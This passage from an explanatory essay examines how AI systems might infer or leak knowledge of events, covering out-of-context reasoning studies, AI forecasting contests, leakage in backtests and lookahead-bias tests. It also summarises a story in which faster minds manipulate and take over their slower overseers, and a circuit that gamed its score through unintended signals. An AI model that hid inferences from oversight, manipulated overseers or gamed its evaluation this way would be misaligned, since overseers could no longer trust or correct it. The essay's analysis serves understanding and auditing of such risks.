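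The other tasks show how much evidence a model can combine. In one, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on examples that each recorded a single toss of a biased coin. For 90% confidence, distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 tosses. The models were often wrong when asked for the bias, but those trained on the 80% coin gave "0.8" a higher probability than the others did. From these probabilities alone, the researchers could identify the coin used to train 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

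The researchers also report that the ability is unreliable. Results varied a lot between training runs and with the wording of the question. Models learned to state simple functions such as x + 14 but struggled with more complicated ones. When trained on a mixture of two functions with no code name to attach the answer to, they beat the baseline but still did poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. Still, the researchers thought that models of that time were unlikely to show this ability in situations that matter for safety, where the reasoning would need to be much more complex. They had also built clean datasets around each hidden fact, whereas clues in ordinary training text are scattered among a vast amount of irrelevant material.

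Wang, Engels and colleagues later suggested a fairly simple mechanism in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). They repeated several such tasks, including the cities, with a smaller Google model, Gemma 3 12B. As a model processes text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers. Fine-tuning often did little more than add one fixed list, called a *steering vector*, to these numbers. When the researchers trained only such a vector instead of fine-tuning the model as usual, and added it wherever the code name appeared, the model could still answer questions about the hidden city. They suggest that the model already has a representation of Paris, with all its associations, and that training finds a vector that moves the representation of "City 50337" towards it.

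If this is right, the model's inference amounts to selecting a concept it already has. That would explain how it can go straight from distances to food. It also suggests that the model would do worse with a hidden place it had never read about, though these experiments didn't test that. But the evidence has gaps. The trained vectors were quite different from the one the researchers got by subtracting the model's numbers for the code name from those for the real name, and they varied between training runs. On the cities task, fine-tuning all of Gemma's layers produced almost no out-of-context reasoning, while fine-tuning a single layer produced some.

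The same process can lead a model to false conclusions. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five language models and argue that correct inferences from new facts and hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, come from a single mechanism. The model learns to associate two concepts that occur together in training and extends the association to new cases. The result is a correct inference if one concept really depends on the other, and a hallucination if they merely occurred together.

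Reasoning from an observation back to its cause seems to be harder for models than following a description. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o learned the names and habits of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then showed the model replies in one of these styles, presented as its own, and asked for its name. It could identify Pangolin but mostly failed with the other two. After seeing replies in Axolotl's style, it was less likely to answer "Axolotl" than before. It was better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot.

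*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several other experiments in which narrow training had much broader effects. Models trained on insecure code could report that the code they write is insecure, and some began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. A model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to act in general as if it lived in that century. The training examples did not state any of these conclusions.

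Searching the training text for the factory's name is therefore an even weaker test than it first appeared. A search of all 25,225 examples for "Paris" as the name of the coded city would find nothing, although together the examples are enough to identify it. The model also leaves no written reasoning for investigators to read. But City 50337 had a fixed location that thousands of examples described, and a model would need comparable clues to predict a fire next Thursday.

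### Predicting the results of experiments

Experimental results make a useful test because researchers can hide a result while giving a model everything that came before it. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2024) took summaries of recently published neuroscience papers and wrote a second version of each with different but plausible results. They then asked language models and 171 human experts to pick the real version. The models were right 81% of the time on average and the experts 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The papers were already public, so a model might have been trained on some of them, but the researchers checked for signs of memorisation and found none.

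By Fano's inequality, 81% accuracy in choosing between two equally likely options requires an average of at least 0.3 bits of information about each result. The models could have got this information from the background and methods described in the summary, combined with decades of earlier papers. Published findings in a field follow patterns, and a model trained on many of the field's papers can learn those patterns without data on the particular experiment.

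In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments from the United States, some of which had not been published when the model's training ended. The experiments had measured 476 effects on a total of 105,165 people. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as various Americans would after reading each experiment's materials, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for the unpublished experiments, where 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together.

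This is a strong result, and memory can't explain the second figure. But it doesn't mean that the model got 90% of the results right, because a correlation ignores scale. A model that predicted every effect to be twice its true size could still score 1. GPT-4 also had an enormous amount of data on the subject of the experiments, which was how Americans respond to arguments and messages. Their attitudes affect both what they write and how they answer surveys.

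### AI forecasters in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had caught up with very good human forecasters on several public tests. One of these, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the best of them, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time.

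A test that finds no difference does not prove there is none. The comparison also depends on a statistical estimate of how superforecasters would have done on later questions, because the institute last collected their forecasts in 2024. The institute says this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but its objections are reasonable. ForecastBench divides its questions into those generated from databases, such as share prices, and those taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets, which are supposed to require more judgement. One question in the second group asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment points out that climate records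 provide much of the answer, and that its clients ask about newer and less well-documented situations. It also says that nobody has examined whether the best systems make their own forecasts or mostly combine market prices. A system that copied market prices could score well without inferring anything itself.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest series called FutureEval, in which teams of people and AI systems answer the same questions. In the spring 2026 season, 173 AI systems forecast on 297 questions. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best systems by an average of 1.25 points a question. Metaculus does not regard this as firm evidence that the professionals were better, since a lead at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four (p = 0.247). The AI systems had closed much of the gap since the four seasons from mid-2024 to mid-2025,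 when the professionals led by between 8.9 and 20 points.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth in the forecasting contest, which had hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times reported that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and about two thousand dollars on it. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and entrants scored more the closer their forecasts were to the truth and the longer they stayed close. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the contest covered only about four months, so the result is only weak evidence about forecasts over years.

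None of these systems works without data about the events it forecasts. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information on each, filters the results and combines forecasts from several models. Another company, Mantic, has a system that can use specialised datasets behind paywalls, according to the Hindustan Times. To forecast the oil price, such a system can draw on this morning's price, recent decisions by producers and what traders expect. Tournament results are therefore good evidence that machines can infer a lot from ample data. There is much weaker evidence that models can forecast from only the wording of a question, such as the small advantage over the base rate in the Polymarket study by Li, Li and Cong.

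In the fire case, a good record in the Metaculus Cup would make a system's estimate based on the inspection report and the restart date more credible, but it would not make it more plausible that a model without such information could predict the day of the fire.

### How much more a better reasoner could infer

Current systems may be far from the limit of what their data allow them to infer. The best-known argument for this is in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence.

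In the story, people on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 see stars change brightness, one a second, in a pattern that turns out to be a message. After about a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, arranged as 256 rows of 512 cells with 32 bits each. They have ten years to think before the next message comes. They look for regularities and work out that the grid is probably a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. To guard against fooling themselves, they show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. The next messages show the objects moving, and the scientists work out the physics of that world.

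The senders are slow-witted beings who are running the Earth as a simulation, and to them the ten years between messages pass in an instant. The humans eventually learn to manipulate them, gain access to their version of the internet and take over. Readers are meant to see themselves as the senders and the humans as a much faster and cleverer AI.

The argument behind the story has four premises:

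1. A limited amount of data does limit what anyone can infer, but the limit is generous. Each new bit can be expected to eliminate up to half of the remaining probability.
2. Human observers, including the best scientists, extract only a tiny part of what their data allow.
3. The laws of physics are simple enough for a good reasoner to think of the right ones before it has much evidence for them. Riemann, for example, invented his geometries before Einstein had a use for them.
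4. Greater intelligence and more time to think bring a reasoner closer to the limit.

Yudkowsky concludes that a far better reasoner could infer far more from the same data, and that people who judge by their own abilities will not expect this. In his most famous example, a superintelligence (a system far more intelligent than any human) watches a falling apple through a webcam. By the third frame, he writes, it would have thought of general relativity as a serious hypothesis, though perhaps not the leading one.

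His standard for perfect reasoning is *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised procedure that no real computer could carry out in full. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives each a starting weight of about 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, and updates the weights as data come in. A hypothesis whose program is 20 bits longer than a rival's starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight, so the data must favour it by a factor of about a million for the two weights to become equal. That takes only 20 bits of evidence, and one uncompressed webcam image of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits.

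The premise about the limit is sound, and Yudkowsky himself states the exception that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. Identifying the day of a fire within a ten-year period takes about 11.8 bits, a negligible fraction of the bits in one webcam image, but an image of an apple contains none of those 11.8 bits unless something in it is correlated with the fire. The number of bits a system has received is therefore a poor guide to what it could know about any particular event.

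A computational physicist who writes as titotal gives a detailed reply in the 2023 essay *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Titotal accepts that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal. From two frames in which the apple has turned slightly, it might work out that the world contains solid three-dimensional objects, and a third frame would let it begin to study acceleration. But after twenty frames of steady acceleration, the twenty-first adds almost nothing. A better camera doesn't help either if something blocks its view.

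The attraction between two apples, which would reveal the law of gravity, is also far too small for the webcam to detect. If each apple weighs 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, Newton's law gives a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons between them. In ten seconds, each would move about a billionth of a metre towards the other. (The essay's figure is a tenth of that because of an error in calculating the acceleration.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls on it. To measure such forces between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure that kept out the wind.

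A reasoner that prefers simple theories could even be misled. Two apples falling side by side accelerate downwards together without visibly approaching each other, so the simplest explanation is that everything in the picture accelerates downwards. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the reasoner would have to assume an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in view. General relativity would be even harder to infer, because the evidence favouring it over Newton's theory came from tiny discrepancies, such as those in Mercury's orbit and in the bending of starlight near the Sun.

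titotal illustrates his essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, and reveals near the end that both are computer graphics. The programs that produced them contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity. Any superintelligence that confidently deduced general relativity from these pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from.

In the comments, one of Yudkowsky's defenders argued that general relativity predicts almost the same force between apples as Newton's theory does, so the frames don't favour either. The choice then depends on which theory is simpler, and a superintelligence might find them about equally simple. titotal replied that Newton's law takes fewer symbols to write and is much easier to compute. The commenter objected that a law's ease of computation is separate from its simplicity. Another defender suggested that apples could not exist without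 chemistry and other deep physics, so just seeing one gives information about those laws. The computer-generated apple is a fairly good answer to this, although a defender could reply that the world that produced the graphics does contain such physics.

Part of the disagreement is about what Yudkowsky claimed. titotal takes him to mean that the superintelligence would give general relativity a fairly high probability, but his wording requires only that it would consider the theory seriously. The weaker claim is quite plausible, since people invented the mathematics without a webcam. But a reasoner with the right theory on a list of candidates can't predict anything until data narrow the list, and titotal's calculations show that the webcam data would not narrow it.

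The story gives less support to the stronger claim than its reputation suggests. The humans infer the rough structure of an alien world from one message. But they need later messages to choose between their theories, and they learn how to manipulate the senders only after watching them for millennia. Much of what they do later depends on information from the senders' internet. The story is also fiction, so it cannot show that any real reasoner would do as well.

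Yudkowsky's argument still gives a reason not to judge data by one's own ability to use them. Other astronomers had access to observations of Uranus and did not find Neptune. GPT-3.5 failed to identify the cities from examples in its prompts, but models fine-tuned on the same set of examples succeeded. So if investigators cannot see how the server's files point to Thursday, their failure is evidence about their own reasoning as well as about the files. A more capable model could have inferred the day from facts they dismissed as irrelevant, such as an order for drying timber or a change in the night shift. But this explains the prediction only if those facts make a fire more probable on Thursday than on Wednesday. Investigators can check that with fire records from other factories, even if they would never have thought of the connection themselves.

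## Hidden pathways between an event and a system

Investigators have to know what reached the server before they can say whether its files point to Thursday. People have misjudged what reached much simpler systems than language models, including a horse and a circuit of ten transistors.

### Clever Hans

In Berlin in the early 1900s, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten showed visitors a horse named Hans that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to add, handle fractions, read and tell the time. Fraud seemed unlikely because von Osten took no money and Hans could answer strangers while his owner was away. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, looked for deliberate signals and found none.

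Oskar Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, then ran experiments and published the results in 1907. He first varied what the questioner knew, for example by having him hold up a number card without looking at it. Hans tapped the right number nearly every time when the questioner knew it, and less than one time in ten when he did not. Pfungst also fitted the horse with large blinkers. Hans was right about nine times in ten when he could see the questioner, and about one time in twenty when he could not.

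So Hans was getting the answers from the questioner, by sight. Pfungst watched the questioners closely and found that they bent forward slightly after asking, to look at the hoof, and Hans then began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they raised their heads very slightly and he stopped. Most of them did not know they were doing it. Pfungst could make Hans tap any number by making the same movements on purpose. Pfungst could also play the horse's part, tapping while someone thought of a number and usually stopping at the right count.

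The commission had looked for someone signaling on purpose, but the signals were unintentional. Watching more ordinary performances would not have helped, because the questioner always knew the answer. Pfungst found the pathway by blocking one possible route at a time and measuring the change in hit rate.

Something similar can happen in a conversation with a language model. Suppose the server's operator has heard a rumour that someone plans to burn down the factory on Thursday. The model first outputs "Tuesday", and the operator asks whether it is sure. It outputs "Wednesday", and the operator asks again. When it outputs "Thursday", the operator stops asking. The transcript contains no statement about the fire, but the operator has supplied the date by choosing when to stop.

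### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a circuit that picked up radio signals although nobody had given it a receiver.

Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many candidate designs, scores each one and builds the next generation from altered and recombined copies of the best. He wanted a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second without the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing. He plugged ten transistors into a board of programmable switches. For each candidate, a computer set the switches, measured the circuit's output and scored it. Ten of the twenty runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

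Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate steadily when the researchers examined them. Layzell had found that evolution started only if he rewarded strong output signals, even when they were just noise. These circuits had apparently scored well by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which stayed steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

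Other circuits also depended on the laboratory around them. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as part of the circuit. Some oscillators ran well until someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell conclude that this kind of evolution can exploit any physical property that influences the circuit, anywhere in its surroundings. They add that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a simulation contains only the influences its programmers thought to include. An investigator who works from a circuit diagram can likewise miss influences that the diagram leaves out.

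This does not make it likely that a language model could pick up a distant fire by radio. The circuits on Layzell's board responded to small changes in voltage, whereas an ordinary computer treats each voltage as a 0 or a 1 and ignores small disturbances. But language models are trained in a similar way. Developers repeatedly adjust a model to improve a score, which favours anything that raises it, including information the developers did not know was in the data.

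### A date from after the cutoff

For language models, most known hidden pathways involve text. Paleka and colleagues first discuss training data from after the stated cutoff. That cutoff may apply only to the main body of training text. Developers usually then train the model on people's reactions to its answers, and those people may have seen more recent news.

The researchers asked an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, when US President Joe Biden met Chinese President Xi Jinping in 2023. The answer was that there was no public record of a specific meeting that year, as expected from the model's cutoff. The researchers then added a system prompt giving its knowledge cutoff as November 2023 and asked again. This time the response first described the meeting as planned, then gave the correct date, 15 November 2023, and the correct place, the Asia-Pacific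 summit in San Francisco. The governments did not announce the meeting until 8 November, after the stated October cutoff.

This looks like a leak, but Paleka and colleagues say in a footnote that they cannot confirm it. The press reported in October that the White House was planning a November meeting with Xi, so the model might have picked 15 November as the most likely date. The question also helped, because it presupposed that Biden and Xi had met in 2023.

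The correct date is only weak evidence of a leak. The dates of the summit were public well in advance, so there were only a few days to choose from. Suppose a model trained only on the October reports would name 15 November one time in five, and a model trained on later news would name it nearly every time. The likelihood ratio is then about five, which means the correct date multiplies the odds of a leak by about five. Someone who thought a leak unlikely beforehand could reasonably still think so. Asking for the building would have been a better test, because Biden and Xi met at Filoli, a country estate south of San Francisco that few people would have guessed from the October reports.

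The example also shows that a model's denial is weak evidence. If the date did come from later training data, the model was wrong when it first answered that it had no record of a meeting, and one sentence in the system prompt was enough to change that answer.

A system prompt can also contain information about the event. The reported Claude prompt that mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration also contained the phrase "semiconductor export restrictions 2025", according to Paleka and colleagues. If a tester had asked that model whether the United States would restrict chip exports in 2025, a correct answer could have come from that phrase rather than from prediction.

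*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much training data can matter. It compared models' predictions of stock trends from January 2023 to June 2024, before their training cutoffs, with their predictions for later periods. On average, the models did 147% better on the earlier period. Differences between the markets of those years could explain some of this, but the gap is much larger than the advantages that forecasting studies usually report.

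### Searches restricted to the past

Testers who run a backtest often let the model search the web but limit the results to pages from before the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues explain why this is unreliable. Website owners update pages without changing the publication date, old articles appear next to new comments, advertisements and sidebars, and search engines often have no record of when a page first appeared. In one example, they searched for Nihon Hidankyo, an organisation of Japanese atomic-bomb survivors, and limited the results to January to September 2024. The search returned a page dated 14 January 2024 that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

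Databases can have the same fault. The energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. A program that appears to predict Enron's collapse from those earnings may be using numbers that did not exist until after the collapse.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common such leaks are. They took 393 settled questions from Metaculus tournaments and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They collected about 100 pages per question from Google, with searches restricted to dates before the question opened, and did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model then graded each page from 0 (nothing useful from after the question opened) to 4 (the answer given outright).

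| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page graded 3 or 4 (major leak) | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page graded 4 (direct answer) | 41% | 55% |

The figures for questions are high partly because the researchers collected many pages for each one. A forecaster that read only the first ten results would encounter fewer leaks. The model's grades are also imperfect. When two people graded 134 pages, the model agreed exactly with them 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

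El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways later information got through. In one, a 2021 question asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, and Google returned a database first published in 2017 that its owners had updated with launches through 2023. In another, the same search returned a 2016 article that revealed nothing about later events, but beside it was a link to a story about a launch in December 2023. In a third, a page about NATO gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland joined in 2023, so a tester who checked only that date would have accepted the page.

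The fourth way is the hardest to filter out. One question, from October 2021, was whether there would be a war between the United States and Iran by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of relations between the two countries from 1951 to 2025. The timeline includes no war, so a reader can infer the answer even though no single sentence states it.

The researchers measured how much leaks improve a forecast using 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. With no search results, the forecasting model had a Brier score of 0.244, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. With only the clean pages, about 74 per question, it scored 0.242. With only the pages graded 3 or 4, about five per question, it scored 0.108. (The paper's summary gives the last two figures as 0.24 and 0.10.) On these questions, nearly all of the apparent benefit of searching came from leaks.

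The effect on a typical backtest would be smaller. The researchers chose these 93 questions because at least one page revealed the answer to each, and they gave the model only the leaking pages, which a forecaster would in practice see mixed in with many others. But a single page can be enough to change a forecast. Tan and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro which leader would be the first to depart by the end of 2025, with a cutoff in June 2025. The search had returned an article that appeared to be from before the cutoff but described events of September. The model gave the eventual outcome a probability of 92% with that article and 0% without it.

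Tan and colleagues use two language models to check retrieved items and keep only those that both models judge authentic and correctly dated. Specialists examined 500 items and found later information in 8.6% without this check and 1.6% with it. In five of the eight remaining cases, the information was only one day too late. In another, it was 24 days too late and described export licences for computer chips as already granted when the US government had not yet issued them.

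Even if every page in a set of search results is old, their order can carry later information, because search engines rank old pages with today's algorithms. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, and the top results included an article on how the Electoral College works. Few people would have connected the date with that subject before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers strongly suspect, but cannot prove, that later events shaped these rankings.

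In the fire case, a tester might search for "furniture factories" in pages from before the fire and find the old inspection report at the top, because thousands of people looked it up afterwards. The report's text is legitimate evidence, but its ranking reveals information from after the fire. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with a simple word-matching method, or with a search model from before the forecast date, and accept that either might find much less useful material.

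### Questions that give away their answers

A backtest can leak answers through the choice of questions alone. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will discover alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because the traveller could not know in 2035 that it was no. Someone in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. If a model receives this question in 2025 and can tell that it is being tested on settled questions, it can infer that the answer is no. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so only her death could have settled the question by 2025.

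Real tests contain such questions. One set of questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024 included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could only be settled early if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of that set had settled early in this way, and that at least 10% of the questions in another set were trivial for the same kind of reason. Even small shares like these can matter because differences between models are also small. If a forecaster scores 0.20 on ordinary questions and 0 on trivial ones, a 10% share of trivial questions lowers the average by 0.02, to 0.18. The four Claude models in the Polymarket study differed from each other by less than 0.01.

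The problem is worse when testers write their questions from old news. Newspapers report what happened and rarely mention what didn't. They also report details that nobody would have asked about in advance. In one set of questions made from news stories, a question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Even weak classifiers answered the yes-or-no questions in this set correctly more than 80% of the time by using shortcuts in the questions.

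That set includes slightly altered questions with the opposite answer, added to balance it. They help even out the share of yes and no answers, but the questions remain oddly specific. A safer rule is to use only questions for which testers could by now have confirmed every possible answer. "Will the furniture factory burn before 2036?" fails this test in 2026, because nobody can yet confirm a no. "Did it burn in September 2026?" passes, as long as the testers did not pick this factory because they had read about the fire.

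Training a model on forecasting questions creates another leak. If it first learns who won an election and then has to "predict" who won the primaries, it can infer much of the second answer from the first. Paleka and colleagues note that sorting the questions by date only partly solves this, because the model then practises predicting the near future and learns little about longer forecasts.

### Asking a model what it recalls

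Outsiders usually cannot search a model's training data, so they need other ways to detect a leak. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) ask the model about the outcome without giving it any information to reason from.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can predict the next day's share price from a headline. The test has four steps:

1. The researcher takes the company and date of each forecast and leaves out the headline. The model receives only the company's name, its stock-market symbol and the date, and has to answer whether the share price rose or fell that day. It may answer only "up", "down" or "unknown", and should choose "unknown" if it does not recall.
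2. The researcher does not wait for the written answer, but reads off the probability that the model gives to each of the three words.
3. The probabilities of "up" and "down" are added together. Gao and colleagues call the sum the *lookahead propensity*, or LAP. It is close to 1 if the model commits itself to a direction and close to 0 if it abstains.
4. The researcher checks whether the model's ordinary forecasts, made with the headline, are more accurate where LAP is high.

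The last step uses a regression of the form

outcome = a + b × forecast + c × LAP + d × (forecast × LAP) + error

If d is positive, the forecasts are more informative on days the model seems to recall than on other days, and if d is zero, there is no difference. Gao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a positive d means that memory has contaminated the forecasts.

The clearest example involves the camera company Kodak. On 28 July 2020 it announced a loan of 765 million dollars from a US government agency to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up" when given only the company, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020. If a researcher shows this model the headline about the loan and it predicts a rise, the prediction is very little evidence of how well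 it can interpret headlines.

The average LAP was well above zero in every year covered by the model's training data, which ended in December 2023. In the following year it fell almost to zero. This is good evidence that the test detects memory, since LAP would probably have stayed high after the cutoff if the model were only guessing with confidence.

The regression also showed contamination. In the period covered by the training data, a forecast one step higher, for instance positive rather than neutral, went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. When LAP was one standard deviation higher, this difference grew by 0.067 points, or about a third. The pattern was similar but weaker when the model predicted companies' investment from transcripts of their calls with investors.

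Companies in the news may be both easier to remember and easier to predict, which would make d positive without any contamination. Gao and colleagues report that d was statistically indistinguishable from zero in 2024, as expected if memory was the cause. But LAP was close to zero for nearly everything in 2024, and a regression cannot precisely estimate the effect of a quantity that hardly varies. The Kodak example and the drop at the cutoff are stronger evidence than this comparison.

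A low LAP does not rule out recall either. In the Biden–Xi case, GPT-4o first answered that it had no record of a meeting. An investigator who stopped there would have recorded no recall. For the factory fire, investigators could ask the model whether the factory burned that Thursday and allow "unknown" as an answer, but they should try several wordings and system prompts. They also need access to the probabilities of individual words, which not every company provides.

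### Using events that nobody could have predicted

In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) choose an event that no one could have predicted from the permitted information, then check whether the model predicts it anyway.

The researchers write the outcome as Y = μ + ε, where μ is the best prediction anyone could make from the permitted information and ε is the unpredictable remainder. By definition, nothing in the permitted information is correlated with ε, so if a model's predictions are correlated with it, the model must have used other information. The data processing inequality limits how much a model's output can reveal about the outcome to what its input contains. The researchers reason in the opposite direction, using the output to show that the model received more information than they had permitted.

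In the first of two tests, a model received transcripts of companies' investor calls from September to November 2019 and was asked to predict each company's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the outputs. Health officials coined that name in February 2020, so the model could not have inferred it from the transcripts.

Other words are harder to classify. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared 3.6 times as often when the researchers asked for risks in 2020 as when they asked for risks in 2019. This suggests that the model was drawing on later events, although a careful analyst might have listed a pandemic as a risk in 2019. One output, about the video-call company Zoom, also included a phrase about more companies shifting to remote work. The phrase could have come from either year, because some companies were already doing so in 2019 and many more followed in 2020.

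The second test used elections to the US House of Representatives in which the winner's margin was between 0.5% and 2%. Political scientists often treat the winners of such close races as effectively random. Given the candidates' biographies, the model picked the winner 70–80% of the time. By Fano's inequality, 75% accuracy on an event with even odds requires at least 0.19 bits of information per race. A biography may contain a little real information, such as which candidate already holds the seat, but it is unlikely to contain that much.

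If a model produces something unpredictable, it had access to information from outside the permitted set. The absence of such output doesn't rule out access, since a model could have learned about the pandemic and not mentioned it.

Sarkar and Vafa also tried some common remedies. Telling the model not to use later information did not stop the leaks, and removing names did not reliably hide what a text was about. With company names deleted from excerpts of the calls, a model could still identify 70% of the companies. With dates deleted, the model's guesses of the year had a correlation of 0.79 with the true year. Other AI systems have similarly recognised patients' race in X-rays in which doctors could not see it. *DatedGPT* (2026) uses a more thorough remedy, which is to train models only on text from before a given date.

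If the model answered after the factory fire, and investigators suspected that it had seen a report of the fire, they could use this method. They could ask for a detail that no inspection report or oven schedule would suggest, such as the name of the passer-by who raised the alarm. A correct name would be much stronger evidence of a leak than a correct date.

### When an audit mistakes an inference for a leak

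Auditors can also mistake harmless information for leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting system in which a language model filters out search results from after the forecast date. A different model then checked 2,272 of the filter's decisions. By the second model's classifications, the filter caught 320 of 341 leaks but also discarded 577 of the 1,931 clean results (29.9%), so nearly two-thirds of the results it discarded were harmless.

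One of these results was a page about the usual weather in Dijon, France. It mentioned June 2025 as a time when a tourist might visit, and the filter misclassified it as a report on weather that had not yet happened. The second model made mistakes too. It flagged a page about the conflict in Ethiopia because the title of a link contained a date three days after the cutoff, although nothing on the page itself was that recent. Murphy points out that his figures compare two models' classifications, and that no person checked which of them was right.

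Specialists checked the filter that Tan and colleagues use by reviewing 40 discarded items, and found none that should have been kept. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. Even if 7% of the discarded items were harmless, a sample of 40 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

Discarding clean pages usually makes a forecaster look worse than it is, because it removes evidence the forecaster could legitimately have used. But it can also make the forecaster look better. Paleka and colleagues describe an article that originally pointed to the wrong outcome and that its publisher later corrected. A forecaster working at the time would have seen the original and might have been misled. In the backtest, the filter removes the corrected article, so the forecaster never sees the misleading version.

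An auditor makes a more basic mistake by calling an event unpredictable because they cannot see how to predict it. Sarkar and Vafa's method works only if the chosen events really are unpredictable, which is easy to ensure with a word that did not yet exist and harder with almost anything else. An auditor in 1846 who believed that nobody could calculate the position of an unseen planet would have concluded that Le Verrier had secretly observed Neptune. An auditor who overlooked the October reports about Xi's visit would likewise conclude that GPT-4o's answer was certainly a leak.

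An auditor looking for leaks needs to check when someone wrote a note, whatever date it refers to. In the fire case, the server's files might contain a note saying that the ovens would restart "next Thursday", a date after the question was asked. If someone wrote that note before the fire, it records a plan that a forecaster is supposed to use, and the auditor would be wrong to report it as a leak.

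### When the prediction affects the event

A pathway can also run from the system to the event. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the *self-fulfilling prophecy*, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

Machine-learning researchers use a broader term, *performative prediction*, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. It covers any case in which a prediction changes the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, if a lender's model rates someone as likely to default, the lender may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make a default more likely. The model's error rate then depends on how the lender uses it as well as on what it has learned about borrowers. Retraining it on the new data may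 not help, because the people it rated badly will still default more often in that data.

Some simple mathematics shows how such a forecast can look excellent. Let p be the published probability that a bank will fail, and f(p) the actual probability once people have read the forecast. The forecast is accurate if f(p) = p. Suppose that

f(p) = 0.02 + 0.9p

Without a published forecast, the bank has a 2% chance of failing. If a respected forecaster publishes a figure of 20%, the publication adds 18 percentage points to that chance, making it 20% as well. A forecaster who did this for a thousand similar banks would see about 200 of them fail and would be perfectly calibrated. If the forecaster had not published the figures, about 20 would have failed.

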